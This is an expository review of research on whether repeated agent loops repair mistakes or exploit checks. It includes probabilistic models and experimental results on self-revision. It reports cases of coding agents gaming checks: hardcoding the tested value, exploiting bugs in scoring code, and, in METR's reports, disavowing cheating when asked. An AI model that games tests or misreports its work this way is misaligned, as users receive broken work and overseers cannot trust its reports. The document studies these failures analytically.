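# Whether repeated agent loops correct errors or find exploits

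## How an agent loop works and why its effect is disputed

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or search the web. The model acts through a tool, observes the result, revises its plan and acts again, a cycle engineers call the agent loop. Companies now give agents whole programming tasks, and an agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before a person checks the result. Researchers and developers disagree about the effect of this repetition. Some think an agent that can see its results will find and fix its mistakes, so more passes produce better work. Others think each pass gives the agent another chance to satisfy whatever measure is used to judge the work without actually doing the work. Both happen, and it is still unclear which dominates under which conditions.

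*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model doesn't change during the loop, so whatever the agent has found out since its first attempt is in the prompt.

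The loop also needs a rule for stopping. In the simplest arrangement, the model decides when it has finished. *Loop engineering*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, recommends a stricter rule for tasks with a measurable goal. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks a condition the user has set, such as the number of tests passed, and sends the agent back to work if the condition isn't met. This continues until the condition is met or the agent runs out of tries, regardless of the quality of the work itself.

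### One bug and several ways to fix it

A bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, illustrates the disagreement between the two views. Django includes an admin page that displays stored data. A user reported that read-only admin pages showed data in JSON, a text format that puts double quotes around its strings, with Python's single quotes instead. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, took this report from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and gave it to a set of language-model tools. One tool wrote a patch for the function that displays the field. Another read the bug report and wrote a test to check that the function, given the value `{"foo": "bar"}`, returns that text with its double quotes. The patch failed the test, so the loop gave the model its code, the test and the log of the failed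 run, and the model wrote a revision that passed.

Code can pass the test here through a real repair or a special case. A real repair converts any value into JSON text and falls back on plain text for the odd value that JSON cannot express. A special case recognises the one value in the test and returns the expected answer, but leaves the defect in place for every other value. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, includes this in its list of hacks, describing it as a branch that routes the reported case around the defect. The model's revision in the Django case converted ordinary values correctly but returned the placeholder for an empty field when JSON could not express the value, so it was neither a real repair nor a special case. It failed Django's own tests, which the model never saw, because they include such a value and expect it to appear as plain text.

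This case illustrates most of the subject's terms. The *check* is whatever shows the agent how well it is doing. Here it was the generated test; elsewhere it may be a score, a judge model or a proof checker. The log of the failed run is *outside feedback*, which is information about an attempt that does not come from the model's own judgement. *Self-correction* is an agent finding and repairing its own mistake, with or without such feedback. An *exploit* is a way to satisfy the check without doing what the task asks, as the special case does. *Reward hacking* is a broader term for any rise in the measured score that does not achieve the intended goal, whether through a deliberate exploit or through overfitting, which is fitting the code too closely to the check. Django's own tests served as *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees and which show whether a good visible score reflects real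 success. The *hidden-test gap* is the score on the visible tests minus the score on the hidden ones.

Tests that the agent writes for itself are hard to classify in these terms. Running the test yields outside feedback, but the model chose the expected answer, so if it misread the task, the test may repeat the mistake. In *FeatureArc* (2026), 52.7% of the work stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests, only slightly more than the 50.4% for all stages.

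The same failure message can help an agent correct an error or exploit the test. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gave agents a test script that prints the input, the program's output and the expected output for a failed case. A programmer would want these facts for debugging, but they are also enough to write a special case that returns the expected output for that input.

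### Honest mistakes, overfitting and deliberate exploits

Work that passes a check, or that an agent submits as finished, can still be wrong for several different reasons. Studies often group these different failures under one name, which makes their figures hard to compare.

The simplest kind of failure is an honest mistake that the loop doesn't fix. The agent tried to do the task, got part of it wrong, and no iteration (one pass through the loop) corrected it. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs on SWE-bench and solved the problem in 44% of them. Those figures don't suggest cheating. Some mistakes remain because the loop acts only on failures that its checks detect. In one condition in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), all 55 programs passed the visible tests before any revision, so the loop changed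 none of them. Five of those programs failed the hidden tests, and more iterations would not have fixed them.

Overfitting occurs when the visible tests shape the code and make it too narrow, though nobody set out to cheat. The idea is older than language models. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), researchers on automatic program repair had already coined "overfitting patch", and "plausible patch" for one that passes every test but is still incorrect. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a database, with visible tests that tried each type of query command separately. Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each command. Each piece passed its own test, but queries that combined several commands, which the specification required, failed because the pieces shared no common record of the tables and columns involved.

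In a deliberate exploit, by contrast, the agent takes a route it has reason to know the user does not want. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In these cases, models exploited bugs in the scoring code, yet showed awareness that this went against the users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Gabor and colleagues found programs that worked through small inputs properly but printed zero for all large ones, since zero was usually right. They called these heuristic solutions and classed them as misaligned behaviour, short of reward hacking, but granted that they could be seen as a best effort at a problem the agent could not solve. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards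 and Innovation, avoid the problem by defining cheating by its effect. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, and so spoils the measurement. In their full write-up for NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, they state explicitly that this definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

That rule is sensible for someone who wants a valid benchmark score, but it is less useful for judging agent loops, because different problems need different remedies. An honest mistake may need only a test that exposes it. Overfitting calls for tests that more closely resemble real use. An agent that deliberately looks for loopholes may respond to a better test by looking for another loophole.

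Many published counts nonetheless combine honest mistakes with exploits. Ahmed and colleagues class every patch that passes the generated test and fails the hidden ones as overfitting, including patches that the model wrote before the loop had shown it that test. Some of those early patches are surely honest mistakes that the generated test missed. Zhao and colleagues call the whole hidden-test gap a "reward hacking gap", though they inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Hidden tests alone also can't separate legitimate solutions from exploits. Gabor and colleagues saw legitimate solutions fail a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an edge case, and heuristic solutions pass every hidden test because the hidden tests had the same blind spot as the visible ones.

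### Where the two views come from

The view that agent loops correct errors grew out of work on iterative refinement. In Self-Refine, a method that Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, with no further training. The method draws on the common experience that a flaw is often easier to spot in a finished draft than to avoid while writing. Coding agents added a real environment that returns error messages, which Self-Refine did not need. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, a 2025 guide to the company's toolkit for developers, claims that agents that can check and improve their own output are more reliable because they catch mistakes before the mistakes compound and get better as they iterate. Anthropic's course page *Give Claude a feedback loop* adds that the agent fixes its own mistakes before an engineer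 sees them.

The argument behind this is a good one. An agent that writes its answer once has to get everything right without seeing anything run, while an agent in a loop starts each iteration with new information, such as a crash or a failed test, that does not depend on the model's opinion of its own work. Early repairs also keep later work from building on mistakes. Without the loop, the user gets the first attempt with its mistakes still in it. However, the guides are a vendor's advice about its own product, and neither passage reports a measurement. The 2025 guide also acknowledges that results depend heavily on the check. It recommends clearly defined rules, with an explanation of which rule failed and why, and describes using a language model as a judge as generally not very robust.

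The suspicion that agent loops find exploits comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test worlds in which they scored the agent on a performance measure it could not see, an early form of today's hidden tests. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 cases of systems that met the literal objective without achieving the intended result. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The post's most important argument for agent loops is that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good optimiser may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer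 one would miss, so a better optimiser can make the same error more harmful.

Goodhart's law describes this more generally. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to cases where people push a useful metric so far that further optimisation becomes ineffective or harmful, and adds that the effect matters more as optimisation of the metric becomes more powerful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains two of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms in terms that also apply to code. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so picking the highest score partly selects for error in the measure, as in choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes into a region where the correlation no longer holds at all, often with little warning.

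An agent loop could end in an exploit even if the agent has no bad intent. A finite set of tests leaves many behaviours untested, so some programs pass without doing the job, and a loop that stops at the first pass may stop at one of them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) applies the same reasoning to repeated sampling. A system could in principle regenerate answers until one is correct, but unit tests and judge models also accept some incorrect answers. If the task is hard and the shortcut is easy, more attempts favour the shortcut. An agent that remembers earlier attempts can also learn the shortcut over time. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often needed several games before they discovered the hack.

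It is uncertain how far the older examples apply to coding agents. The robot arm learned through training, which changed the system itself, and it had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the number. A coding agent's model stays fixed during the loop and can read the request in plain language. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nevertheless treats the behaviour of present-day agents as continuous with the examples in the 2020 collection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed. Over-optimising is merely useless for the goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful in the strong form. Harm is more likely when the discrepancy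 is long-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not so rare. For an agent loop, the weak form would mean wasted iterations, and the strong form would mean that further revision ruins work that was already sound.

### What evidence could decide between them

A rising pass rate does not settle the dispute, because it is consistent with both views. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and the visible tests pass on 40 of them after the first iteration and on 70 after the tenth. If 36 of the 40 and 62 of the 70 also pass hidden tests, the loop has added 26 real successes and four false ones. If the hidden-test figures are instead 36 and 38, it has added two real successes and 28 false ones. The visible pass rate is the same in both cases. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates is not enough on its own either, because it grows from four points to eight even in the first case, where the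 agent completes far more tasks correctly.

Studies therefore need to count real and false successes separately. They also need to follow individual tasks, because revision can break what already worked. When Ahmed and colleagues ran a loop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, and the net gain on the hidden tests was five patches.

A study also has to vary the number of iterations while keeping everything else fixed. If it compares an agent that loops with a different agent that does not, it confounds the effect of the loop with the other differences between them. *GhostAPI-V* (2026), a study of code repair, has a cleaner design. It starts every form of revision from the same 192 first attempts and gives one group a retry instead of test feedback. Hidden-test success rose from 37.5% to 52.1% with the retry and to 58.3% with the feedback. Without the retry group,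 a reader would have credited the feedback with the whole gain, though another attempt alone produces most of it. Zhao and colleagues track the hidden-test gap at each step of a long search, which comes closer still to showing what more iterations do.

Someone then has to examine the false successes and classify them. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method that generates several candidates at each turn and keeps the one a selector model prefers. A judge model reviewed all 2,300 passing attempts and labelled 17 as reward hacking, at similar rates with and without the method. This is direct evidence on exploits, but it doesn't cover passing solutions that are merely wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which makes any pass unambiguously a cheat. Because such tasks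 contain no real successes to compare with the cheating, they can show how readily an agent exploits a check but not whether exploits outweigh repairs in ordinary work.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, says that reports of reward hacking should state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the agent had a chance to inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists after the evaluators close the loophole. The last item bears most directly on the dispute. If real success rises once the loophole is closed, the agent could do the task and the flawed check had steered it towards the exploit. If the agent turns to another loophole instead, the better check has only replaced one exploit with another.

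## What simple models predict about extra iterations

Two simple calculations show when extra iterations should help. One models an agent that keeps revising an answer, and the other models an agent that keeps attempting a task until the check accepts an attempt. Both leave out most of what happens in a real agent loop, but they show which quantities matter and that some natural guesses about long runs are wrong.

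### Revision can repair answers and break them

Suppose an agent revises every answer once per iteration. The *fix rate*, f, is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer right. The *break rate*, b, is the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. If a(t) is the share of right answers after t revisions, the next share consists of the right answers that survive and the wrong ones that the revision repairs:

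a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − b) + (1 − a(t))f

If each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b, expected accuracy moves towards f/(f + b), and each revision multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − f − b. With f = 0.2 and b = 0.05, accuracy settles at 80%, where revising 100 answers corrects four and breaks four on average. If 50 of the 100 answers are right at the start, the first revision corrects 10 and breaks 2.5 on average, so accuracy rises to 57.5%. If 90 are right at the start, it corrects two and breaks 4.5, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. Each revision multiplies the distance from 80% by 0.75, so after ten revisions accuracy is about 78% in the first case and 81% in the second.

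The agent in the second group has more right answers to lose, though it is no worse at revising. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates that revision raises accuracy only if the fix rate exceeds the break rate multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before revision. That multiplier is 3 when accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. At 95%, a break rate above about 5.3% lowers accuracy even if revision fixes every wrong answer. Zhang (2026) measured both rates across 29 open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* and considers the effect especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

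*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and tests it. It estimates the two rates from a single round of revision and uses them to predict the accuracy curve, which closely matched the results of five actual rounds on eight models and eight datasets. The models had no outside feedback in these tests, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can run their code. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to decide when to revise. It estimates the starting accuracy on each question and skips revision if that accuracy is already at or above the limit.

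A check can change the outcome by determining when the loop stops. A *sound* check never accepts a wrong answer. If it also recognises right answers, the loop stops at the first one, and no later revision can break it. The break rate is then zero, and accuracy after t revisions is 1 − (1 − f)^t(1 − a(0)). With f still at 0.2, the group that started at 50% reaches 95% after ten revisions and tends towards 100%. The agent is no better at repairing answers, but the check prevents its repairs from being undone. Yang and colleagues confirmed this limit by giving models a perfect verifier. Reitich applies the same logic to an earlier GPT-4 experiment that did not revise answers known to be right. The number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195 out of 200, so there must have been four repairs and no breakages.

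### Why the two rates may not stay constant

The formula assumes that f and b are the same at every revision, which is doubtful even if each question has its own fixed rates. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, and half of them have a 40% chance of repair per revision while the other half have none. The average fix rate starts at 20%. After two revisions, 18 of the repairable answers and all 50 of the others are still wrong, so the average fix rate has dropped to 11%. Anyone who measured f in the first round would overestimate how many answers a long loop repairs.

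Some evidence supports an early stop of this kind. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which ran up to five passes, the additional information gained fell to near zero after the first revision in every configuration. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a hypothesis for why extra passes would hurt strong models most: their errors may be "deeper" and resist correction, while weaker models make shallow errors that are easy to fix. If it is right, the agent that starts at 90% has a lower fix rate as well as more to lose. Yang and colleagues report that their data support constant rates, but most of the movement in such a curve comes in the first rounds, so a good fit over five rounds is a fairly weak test.

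The rates also depend on the model's input. Reitich argues that they belong to a particular operation on particular tasks with particular inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues describe them as characteristics of the model. In one of Reitich's tests, revision broke 28 working programs out of 357, and adding material from a second model to the prompt raised that number to 100. This matters for agents because their prompts grow with every iteration.

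That growth causes another problem for the formula, which requires the next answer to depend only on whether the current one is right. Yang and colleagues came close to this condition by showing the model only its last answer, but a coding agent's prompt holds everything since the start of the task. Reitich tested how well measured rates combine, using two different operations in a row. The combined prediction was close on average within each sample of tasks, but a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points in one group of tasks.

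### A loop that stops at the first accepted try

The worry about exploits comes from a different calculation. If each independent try has probability e of ending in an exploit that the check accepts, the chance of at least one such exploit in n tries is 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.02, this is 18% for 10 tries and 64% for 50, so a long enough loop seems almost certain to end in an exploit.

That is too pessimistic for many loops because it ignores honest success. A fuller model also gives each try a chance s of passing the check by actually doing the task, and ends the task at the first accepted submission. With s = 0.3, most tasks end in honest success, and only 6% end in an exploit within 10 tries. The odds of honest success against exploit are the same on every try, so on identical tasks, more tries produce more accepted work, but exploits still make up e/(s + e) of it, or about 6%.

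Real workloads are not made of identical tasks. Suppose the agent can solve half of its tasks with s = 0.3 per try and cannot solve the other half at all, while e is 0.02 throughout. For every 1,000 tasks, the expected results are:

| Tries allowed | Honest successes | Exploits | Unfinished | Exploits as share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 20 | 830 | 12% |
| 10 | 459 | 122 | 419 | 21% |
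| 50 | 469 | 349 | 182 | 43% |

Exploits make up a growing share of passes because solvable tasks leave the loop early, so later tries are mostly on unsolvable ones. The agent is no more likely to exploit the check on its fiftieth try than on its first. By the tenth try, 98% of the solvable tasks have left the loop. The next 40 tries add about 10 honest successes and 227 exploits.

Letting the agent give up greatly reduces exploits. Suppose each try on an unsolvable task has a 2% chance of ending in an exploit and a 10% chance of ending with the agent giving up. Then only one in six unsolvable tasks ends in an exploit, however long the loop runs. Exploits level off at about 20% of accepted work, but would climb to 53% if the agent couldn't give up. A loop that sends the agent back whenever it tries to stop, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* guide recommends for measurable goals, prevents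 it from giving up until the tries run out.

The calculation assumes that the agent gives up only on impossible tasks. If it gives up just as often on solvable ones, honest successes fall from 469 to 357 per 1,000, and exploits still make up 23% of accepted work. The benefit therefore depends on the agent recognising which tasks are impossible.

### The ceiling on resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* contains a similar model of a simpler loop, which draws fresh solutions until one passes the unit tests. Most of the wrong programs that pass contain ordinary mistakes rather than exploits. For example, one function should return the positive numbers in a list but also converts them to whole numbers, and it passes because the visible tests contain only whole numbers. The arithmetic is the same whatever the cause, so e can stand for any wrong work that the check accepts.

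Resampling cannot make a passing solution more likely to be correct. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, more tries cannot raise its accuracy above 80%, and a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will stay ahead. This limit doesn't apply with a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs. If the checker sometimes rejects a valid proof, for instance because it runs out of time, the system can generate another.

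The paper's theoretical model mixes easy and hard tasks, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. Each try succeeds with probability 0.87 on the easy 58% of tasks and 0.13 on the other 42%, and the tests reject three-quarters of wrong programs. On a hard task, a try is therefore more likely to produce a wrong program that passes (22%) than a correct one (13%). The model predicts that wrong programs make up 16% of accepted programs after one try and 28% if tries are unlimited.

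How many tries are worthwhile then depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does 70% as much harm as a correct program does good, further tries on hard tasks lose value on average, and the best limit in the theoretical model is three tries or fewer. The paper's measurements on real samples agree with this. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more tries for some models and slowly for others, and the paper identifies no clear reason for the difference. The models were also old and weak and drew each solution without feedback, so the exact limits should not carry over to current agents, though the ceiling applies to any loop that resamples against an imperfect check.

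### Uneven checks and agents that learn

The table above assumes the same e for every task, and much of its result depends on that assumption. If instead 90% of the checks are sound and the other 10% have e = 0.2, the average e is still 0.02. Exploits are again 12% of accepted work after one try, but only 13% after 50 tries, because an agent stuck on an impossible task with a sound check never finds an exploit. If half the checks are flawed, with e = 0.04, the share reaches 34% after 50 tries.

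So predicting what a long loop will do requires knowing how many checks have a flaw at all, as well as the average exploit rate. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, more than one in ten passing programs were wrong on 70 of 150 tasks in one benchmark and on 128 of 321 in another. Flawed tests were common there but far from universal, which suggests the real growth lies somewhere between these cases.

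The tries may not be independent either. An agent that misreads a request on its first try may well misread it again on its second. Each failure then makes the next try less likely to succeed, so extra iterations add fewer successes than the formula predicts, and possibly fewer exploits.

Learning from earlier tries can raise or lower the share of accepted results that are exploits. If each try has probability s of passing the check with a correct solution and e of passing with an exploit, that share is e/(s + e). If error messages help the agent and raise s from 0.3 to 0.6 while e stays at 0.02, the share falls from 6% to 3%. If the agent learns how the check works and e rises from 0.02 to 0.1 while s stays at 0.3, the share rises to 25%. The agent can learn both kinds of lesson from the same test log. Its memory is the main reason to expect more from a loop than from resampling, but also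 to fear that exploits become more frequent during a run, as the late discoveries in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* suggest.

### Keeping the candidate with the highest score

Some loops continue after the first pass. In best-of-N, the system generates N candidates and a selector keeps one, often the one with the highest score. Long optimisation runs also keep revising in search of a better score. An honest success doesn't end these loops, so an exploit can still appear later. If an exploit can reach a score that honest work cannot, the selector will keep an exploit whenever the batch contains one. The pessimistic formula 1 − (1 − e)^N then applies in full. With e = 0.02, the winner is an exploit 18% of the time with 10 candidates and 87% of the time with 100.

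Selection also distorts the score when nobody is cheating, through the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose each candidate's score is its real quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best score among 10 candidates will be 2.2 above the mean, and the best among 100 will be 3.5 above it. In both cases, on average, half of that margin is real quality and half is error.

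In this example, more candidates still produce better work, but the score overstates the improvement by a growing amount. If the errors are long-tailed, further selection can instead do harm, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe as the strong form of Goodhart's law.

### Reusing the same tests

An agent that consults the same tests at every iteration can gradually overfit to them, even if each step looks like good practice. Statisticians studied this problem in human data analysis before language-model agents existed. They call an analysis adaptive when earlier test results influence what the analyst tries next.

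*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing a test set can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. Its experiment used random features and random labels, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. A simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the labels in the training data, confirmed each correlation on a separate test set of 10,000 examples, and combined 500 of the confirmed features into a classifier. Its accuracy on that same test set was over 63%, because each feature had matched the labels slightly by luck in both sets and the classifier combined these chance matches.

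The damage depends on how much the analyst learns from the test set. Dwork and colleagues prove that if an analysis has at most a probability β of misleading on fresh data, that bound rises to 2^k × β once the analyst has received k bits of information from the same data. A risk of one in a million could rise to about one in a thousand after ten pass-or-fail answers. This is a worst case, but a coding agent's test log contains far more than ten bits, and the agent needs this detail to repair its mistakes. Their remedy is to limit what the analyst learns. If the training and test results agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives the test result with some random noise added.

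Blum and Hardt analysed the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). Teams in these competitions submit repeatedly and see their score each time. A team that exploits the scores can inflate its result by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions allow twice the inflation. Blum and Hardt propose releasing a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. The possible error then grows far more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

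Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition. One explanation they suggest for such cases is that a competitor who uses the leaderboard only to check whether the latest version is clearly better than the last is already roughly following their rule. An agent might do the same, or it might use every small change in the score to decide what to do next. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task with coin-flip labels, where any consistent score above 50% can only come from fitting the public test set. The theory also implies that evaluators can't treat a test as hidden once its results guide the agent's next steps.

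### When choosing among actions improves an agent

Selection can also happen within a single attempt, when a selector model chooses which of several proposed actions to run at each turn. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* proves that, under a certain condition, this makes the agent better, or at least no worse.

The condition uses the *advantage* of an action, which is the expected final reward if the agent takes the action and then carries on as usual, minus the expected reward if it acts as usual from the start. According to the paper's Proposition 2, the selector does not lower the agent's expected reward if the selected actions have an average advantage of zero or more. The average covers the situations that the agent reaches while using the selector, with earlier turns counting somewhat more than later ones.

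This is easier to satisfy than the textbook condition, which requires the chosen actions to be at least as good as the agent's usual ones in every situation. A selector may choose badly in some situations if it makes up for it in others. But testing a selector on recordings of the original agent is not enough, because the selector's choices may lead to situations that are not in those recordings. The proposition cannot establish that any particular selector is good enough, though the paper's accuracy gains of 5–10% suggest that some are.

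The proposition also concerns only the reward, which in practice comes from a check. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of completing its task honestly and passing the check. An honest action would raise that chance to 45%. An exploit would pass the check 95% of the time but leave the task undone. Measured by the check, the honest action has an advantage of 5 points and the exploit has an advantage of 55. Measured by task completion, the exploit has an advantage of minus 40. A selector that always preferred the exploit would satisfy the condition and improve the agent's score.

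## Experiments on whether revision repairs mistakes

Researchers can measure fix and break rates directly by giving a model questions with known answers, having it revise its replies, and counting how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. The outcome depends mostly on what information the model gets between attempts. Models that only reread their own work tend to gain little and often lose accuracy. Accuracy usually improves when models see an error message or a failed check, but some stop improving even when the feedback is perfect.

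### Revision without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

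Earlier work had reported gains of roughly 7% and 15% on the same two sets of questions. Huang and colleagues found that those gains came from the stopping rule, which compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. Under that rule, by Reitich's later count, GPT-4 corrected four wrong answers and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't stop the loop this way. When GPT-3.5 had to revise without that check, it kept about three-quarters of its maths answers, and more of its changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

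Two other comparisons had also made revision look better than it was. In Self-Refine's test of writing text under a set of constraints, revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, instead of leaving some for the feedback, the first drafts scored 81.8% and revision lowered that to 75.1%. They also tested having copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on the maths problems, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

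In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) traced much of the weakness of rereading to how models judge their own answers. They had eight open-weight models write out their reasoning one step at a time and then judge whether the final answer was right. If a model judged its answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step, and the program restarted it from just before that step. When an answer key replaced the model's judgement of the final answer, this loop raised accuracy by 20–40%. When the models judged for themselves, the loop made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

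At these rates the loop loses more than it gains once a model gets above about 36% on its first attempt. Samanta and colleagues also collected nine judgements at each iteration and tried several rules for combining them. The last column of the table follows from the two rates:

| When the loop keeps revising | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | First-attempt accuracy above which the loop does harm |
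|---|---|---|---|
| A single judgement is "wrong" | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine judgements is "wrong" | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of nine are "wrong" | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine are "wrong" | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

A cautious rule halves the damage and nearly halves the repairs as well, so the break-even point hardly moves.

The models' judgements also got worse in later iterations. They flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised a much smaller share of the right ones. Selection probably explains some of this decline, since right answers that a model readily recognises leave the loop early and the ones it doubts remain. Whatever the cause, a right answer that stays in the loop risks being changed to a wrong one in every iteration.

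The break rate varied with how a run ended. It was 2.5% when the model accepted an answer, 51% when the model judged an answer wrong but could find no faulty step, and 77% when the loop ran out of iterations. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the system return the first answer whenever the loop ended without an accepted one. With that safeguard, the loop fixed more answers than it broke at nearly every iteration. They tested maths, science and common-sense questions rather than software, but the finding is a reason to keep an agent's first version, because the latest one may be worse if the agent has run out of tries.

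### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

A model can be good at spotting its errors and still bad at repairing them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers to harder school maths problems as wrong, but corrected only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, so it must have repaired many answers by solving the problem again, without noticing they were wrong.

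The same study asked the models to locate their errors and then gave them these self-generated hints. The correction rate fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. The paper concludes that such hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected eight of its 30 wrong answers with the hint and only five without it. Accurate hints probably help. In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, a model was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer if it restarted from a point before its first real mistake.

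Those 30 answers are also the main support for the hypothesis that strong models make deeper errors. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the lowest correction rate (17%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Each model also classified its own errors as shallow or deep. The study asked for revisions of wrong answers only, so it gives no break rate.

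*Reflection or Re-Generation?* more cleanly separates noticing an error from correcting it. It gave five models 709 four-option maths questions, told them only whether each first answer was right or wrong, and let them answer again. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points over unaided reflection. The gain over the first answers was somewhat smaller for most models (6.4 points instead of 7.4 for GPT-4o), because unaided reflection had lowered their accuracy.

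Much of the benefit came from the models keeping their right answers, which they did 97–99.9% of the time. When told that an answer was wrong, they found the right one 17% to 41% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick among the three remaining options. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B were at the bottom of that range, far below chance, so they must often have repeated their first answer or switched to another plausible but wrong one. But Mistral changed only 2.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and at those rates revision would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 89%.

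Without the signal, reflecting on an answer was no better than answering again without seeing it, and was slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models also lost points, 0.4 for GPT-5-mini and 1.1 for GPT-5.2. Human annotators following the same two-pass procedure improved from 83% to 88% on average, so revision could improve answers on this task. However, the prompt may have put the models at a disadvantage, because it presented the first answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. On a separate task of rating film reviews, a more neutral prompt led to far fewer revisions and a smaller loss of accuracy.

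### Task format and the case for self-correction

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice formats, with up to five rounds of revision. Open-ended answers improved quickly in the first round or two, as revisions replaced misconceptions with facts. They then levelled off or got worse, as revisions began to replace right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers hardly changed, with models keeping their right choices and most of their wrong ones.

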